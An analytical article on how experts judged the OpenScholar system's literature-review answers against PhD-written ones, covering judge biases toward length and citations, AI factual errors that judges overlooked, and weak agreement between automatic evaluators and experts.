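Twelve doctoral students and postdocs at US research institutions wrote the answers, in fields from astrophysics to bioimaging. All had at least three years of research experience, and they spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer.

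GPT-4o without search, OS-8B and OS-GPT4o answered the same questions. A judge read a question with one AI answer and the expert's answer, unlabelled and in random order. The judge rated both from 1 to 5 for organization, coverage, relevance and usefulness, then chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took about five minutes on average.

Of the 16 judges, 12 had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. Each item had one to three judges. The preprint reports their agreement as 0.68 without naming the statistic. If it is the share of identical verdicts, two experts judging the same item disagreed nearly a third of the time.

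Judges may have been able to tell which answer came from an AI even with the labels removed. The sample answers from OS-GPT4o in the preprint contain formatting marks for bold type and stock phrases such as "In conclusion", which a judge who uses chatbots would probably recognize. It is unclear whether this would have helped the AI or the experts.

### How often the judges preferred the AI answer

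| AI system | AI answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OS-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OS-GPT4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The University of Washington gave the same rates, rounded, for the published version. The judges preferred OS-8B's answer 51% of the time and the expert's 37% of the time, with the rest ties.

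With so few questions, though, OS-8B's lead is uncertain. If each question counts once, it won about 55 comparisons and lost about 40. If judges had no preference, a gap that large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. OS-GPT4o won about 76 and lost 25, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) overstates what the experts had to write. Their answers averaged 290 words in the preprint and took less than an hour to write, so the study doesn't compare OpenScholar with reviews published in journals.

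### Why coverage mattered most

The judges' ratings help explain their choices. The numbers in brackets show the difference from the experts' answers in the same comparisons, and the last column gives the share of answers with a usefulness rating of 4 or 5:

| AI system | Coverage | Organization | Relevance | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 69.7% (−13.9) |
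| OS-8B | 4.30 (+0.7) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 72.1% (+8.7) |
| OS-GPT4o | 4.38 (+0.9) | 4.47 (+0.8) | 4.30 (0.0) | 80.0% (+22.5) |

The judges preferred OS-8B's answers to the experts' more often than not. OS-8B's answers had better coverage, but they were less well organized and less relevant to the question. Answers from GPT-4o without search were better organized than the experts' but had slightly worse coverage, and they lost most of their comparisons.

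The judges' written explanations support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Asai and colleagues read a random sample of 59 explanations and found that 29% (about 17) mentioned coverage as a key factor, 23% (about 14) relevance, 12% organization and 9% citations.

The judges and the writers also had different instructions. To earn full marks for coverage, an answer had to include important points that the question didn't explicitly ask for. The writers' instructions were to answer the question and cite their sources, with no mention of breadth. An expert who answered exactly what the question asked could therefore get full marks for relevance but not for coverage.

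The absolute ratings are less reliable than the differences. The differences in the table imply that the judges found 83.6% of the experts' answers useful when comparing them with GPT-4o's, but only 63.4% when comparing them with OS-8B's and 57.5% with OS-GPT4o's. The experts' answers were presumably the same each time, so either the judges rated each answer in relation to the one beside it, or more lenient judges happened to handle the GPT-4o comparisons.

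### Whether the judges simply preferred longer answers

OS-8B's answers averaged 579 words and OS-GPT4o's averaged 716, two to two and a half times the experts' 290. People often favour the longer of two texts, so length could explain the result. GPT-4o without search averaged 281 words, about as many as the experts, and usually lost. That fits equally well with the length explanation and with the idea that searching improves coverage.

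The gap in length may be even wider in the published version. Times Higher Education reports that the experts' answers averaged 424 words and the two AI systems' answers averaged 706 and 1,447, but it doesn't make clear which average belongs to which system. A new way of counting words can't easily explain the change, because the averages did not all grow by the same proportion. The published averages may cover more answers, since the University of Washington mentions 250 long expert answers, while the preprint has 208.

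To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarize OS-GPT4o's answers to 50 random questions in under 300 words each. The summaries averaged about 333 words. Judges preferred them to the experts' answers, or declared a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full answers.

The result with shortened answers is good evidence that OS-GPT4o doesn't need a much longer answer to compete with the experts. But the 75% figure comes from 50 questions, so its margin of error is about 12 points, and the preprint doesn't separate wins from ties. If many were ties, shortening the answers could have reduced OS-GPT4o's lead considerably. The team did not repeat the test with OS-8B, whose original lead was smaller.

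The summaries probably contained more information per sentence than the experts' answers, because GPT-4o could choose the best material from long answers of about 700 words and compress it. The test therefore controls for length but not for the amount of information, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out which answer helps a reader more. The judges often wrote that both the summaries and the experts' answers needed more detail.

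The summaries scored higher for coverage than the full answers (4.6 versus 4.38), even though a summary can't cover more than the original. The sample of questions or the judges may explain this, but it suggests that small differences in these ratings mean little.

Other studies disagree about how much length influences experts. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, who compared pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. Length had a little over half the effect that it has on Chatbot Arena, a site where the general public compares chatbots. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, taking content and citations into account, and found no significant effect of length. But in ResearchQA, a set of 169 expert comparisons, an answer longer by one standard deviation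 was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win. The effect seems to depend heavily on the setting, so neither result can replace a larger test of length on OpenScholar's own answers.

### An example: cooling levitated nanoparticles

One question in the study was how to cool the centre-of-mass motion of levitated nanoparticles. Physicists can hold a tiny particle in a vacuum with a focused laser beam, but it still jiggles. Cooling reduces this movement, ideally to the quantum ground state, the state with the lowest possible energy.

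The expert described three methods:

- Feedback cooling measures the particle's position and pushes against its movement.
- Cavity cooling places the particle between mirrors so that the light it scatters carries energy away.
- A newer form of cold damping shifts the laser trap itself and could work for several particles at once.

The expert gave the temperatures that the first two methods had reached and noted that both had achieved the ground state.

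OS-GPT4o also described cavity cooling, feedback cooling and cold damping. It added a method that applies electric forces to a charged particle and tunes them with a machine learning algorithm. For most methods, it discussed advantages and limitations, such as the need for precise alignment. However, the preprint includes only the first part of this answer, and that part doesn't mention that anyone has reached the ground state.

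The judge gave both answers 5 for organization. The expert's answer scored 5 for relevance and 4 for coverage, and OS-GPT4o's scored 4 for relevance and 5 for coverage. The judge preferred OS-GPT4o's answer because it was more detailed, despite poorly chosen citations, such as theoretical papers cited for experimental techniques.

In one answer, OS-GPT4o explained how feedback cooling works by citing a paper whose title describes a theory of cavity cooling, a different method. The paper may well describe feedback cooling in its introduction. If so, that passage would support the sentence and earn a good citation score, but a physicist who wants to build the apparatus needs the experimental paper.

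### What a five-minute judgment can miss

An expert's answer and one from OS-GPT4o together come to about 1,000 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words per minute, a judge needs just over four minutes to read both. That leaves less than a minute to give eight ratings and a verdict, and almost no time to open a cited paper. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to factual correctness or citation accuracy, and that some questions may have fallen outside a judge's immediate area of expertise.

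The preprint includes five of the judged pairs. In three of them, the AI answer won despite problems that the judges apparently overlooked or did not mind.

One question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. OS-GPT4o wrote that alginate capsules of 100 to 200 micrometres can cross it. The brain's capillaries are less than 10 micrometres wide, so capsules of that size could not fit through them. The cited paper's title describes delivering gene products to the rodent brain, so researchers probably implanted the capsules directly. The judge preferred this answer because it listed capsules that could cross the barrier.

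Another question was about the latest work on using autoregressive language models, which predict the next word, to search for passages, and how they compare with bidirectional encoders. OS-8B's answer wrongly described ERNIE-Search and coCondenser, which use bidirectional encoders, as autoregressive. It also gave three different values for the performance of "the bi-directional encoder-based method" on what appeared to be the same dataset. The judge scored the answer 5 for organization, relevance and coverage. They noticed that the expert had covered more recent work but still slightly preferred OS-8B's answer, because the question seemed to come from a novice who would want a broad overview.

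The third problem, which was easier to spot, was that OS-8B listed the same paper twice, as items 3 and 5, when asked for papers on generating difficult reasoning problems. The judge still gave the answer full marks for organization, although under the instructions only answers without unnecessary repetition should get that rating.

Judges can catch an error in five minutes if it is visible in the text. When a question asked for recent experiments on the Casimir force, a tiny attraction between surfaces in a vacuum, OS-GPT4o described many experiments from papers dated 2006 to 2012, while the expert described three from 2017 to 2021. The judge preferred the expert's answer because OS-GPT4o's experiments were out of date, which was obvious from the years in the citations.

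These examples can't show how common such errors are, because Asai and colleagues chose them, and the experts' answers may contain errors too. But the examples make it hard to treat a preference for OpenScholar as evidence that its answers are more accurate. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with a review that a language model wrote on papers it had selected itself. The review seemed competent at first, but it was so general that readers could hardly trace its evidence back to the papers.

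### Whether citations swayed the judges

OS-8B cited an average of 21.6 papers per answer, and the experts cited 6.0. Their automatic citation scores were similar, but a judge without time to check sources might take a long reference list as a sign of quality.

When members of the public compare chatbot answers, they seem to favor irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that support the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) examined votes on answers from chatbots with search and estimated how strongly each type of citation was associated with winning. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones.

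Researchers appear to be more discerning about citations. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to classify the citations in SciArena's answers. Supporting citations were associated with a preference for an answer (coefficient 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones with a preference against it (−0.154), while the number of citations had little effect. Hou and colleagues found that experts preferred answers with fewer citations, as long as these came from a wider range of sources. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite from its own voting platform, where the number of citations almost decided the votes on literature reviews.

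The SciArena results are probably the better guide to OpenScholar's judges, because they were also active researchers. Only 9% of the judges' sampled explanations mentioned citations as a key factor, so the number of references probably did not decide many comparisons.

### Agreement with the automatic judge

The judges' ratings also provide a check on Prometheus, the evaluator model that had rated writing quality on the same questions. This table shows the average ratings from both:

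| AI system | Organization: judges / Prometheus | Coverage: judges / Prometheus | Relevance: judges / Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4.63 / 4.06 | 4.06 / 3.94 | 4.50 / 4.21 |
| OS-8B | 3.82 / 3.92 | 4.30 / 4.44 | 4.00 / 4.02 |
| OS-GPT4o | 4.47 / 4.63 | 4.38 / 4.50 | 4.30 / 4.23 |

The judges and Prometheus ranked the systems in the same order for coverage. For organization, the judges rated GPT-4o without search highest, while Prometheus rated it well below OS-GPT4o. Across the three qualities, the judges' averages for these two systems are nearly identical (4.40 and 4.38), but Prometheus's average is almost 0.4 points higher for OS-GPT4o (4.45 against 4.07).

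Prometheus's ratings of individual answers matched the judges' much less closely than the averages suggest. The correlation was highest for organization, but even there it was only 0.21 for OS-GPT4o's answers and 0.34 for OS-8B's (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). On the relevance of OS-GPT4o's answers, Prometheus gave the same rating as the judges only 36% of the time.

Part of the problem is that most ratings were 4 or 5, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The judges may also have disagreed about these ratings, since the published agreement of 0.68 covers only which answer they preferred. But Prometheus is clearly a poor substitute for an expert in deciding whether a particular answer is good.

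Later models were not much better at this. Zhao and colleagues gave language models 2,000 pairs of answers that researchers had voted on and had them pick the better answer in each pair. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching the researchers' choice 65.1% of the time, and GPT-5, the newest model tested, matched it 63.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. When a second expert assessed a sample of the pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

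### Slower expert assessments

In the study of Spanish plume literature, Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave all 102 articles to three AI tools, NotebookLM, Codex and Claude Code, running on models from 2026. This removed the problem of access to papers. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written which, and one also checked quotations against the articles.

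Both experts found the syntheses largely accurate but rated every tool lower for insight than for accuracy. One expert's average ratings were 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The other, who had led the published review of the same articles, gave higher averages of 3.7 to 4.3 for accuracy and 3.2 to 4.2 for insight. OpenScholar's judges did not rate insight separately, so an answer that listed many findings without drawing anything new from them could still score very well.

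The experts also found errors that a quick reading would probably miss. NotebookLM used only two direct quotations, and both citations were wrong. It attributed one sentence to an article when the words came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. One synthesis described a warm conveyor belt, a stream of warm air in a weather system, as bringing cooler air. All three overstated the agreement in the literature, although they were instructed not to claim a consensus without evidence.

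The low ratings for insight may be partly due to those instructions, which were meant to prevent errors and didn't call for interpretation. The two experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and one ranked Claude Code first while the other narrowly preferred Codex. The study covered one topic and ran each tool once, so it can't establish which tool is best, but both experts criticized all three for a lack of insight.

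Neither this study nor SciArena had experts rate human-written answers alongside AI-generated ones. Their results can show where newer systems fall short, but not whether a scientist would have written a better answer in an hour.
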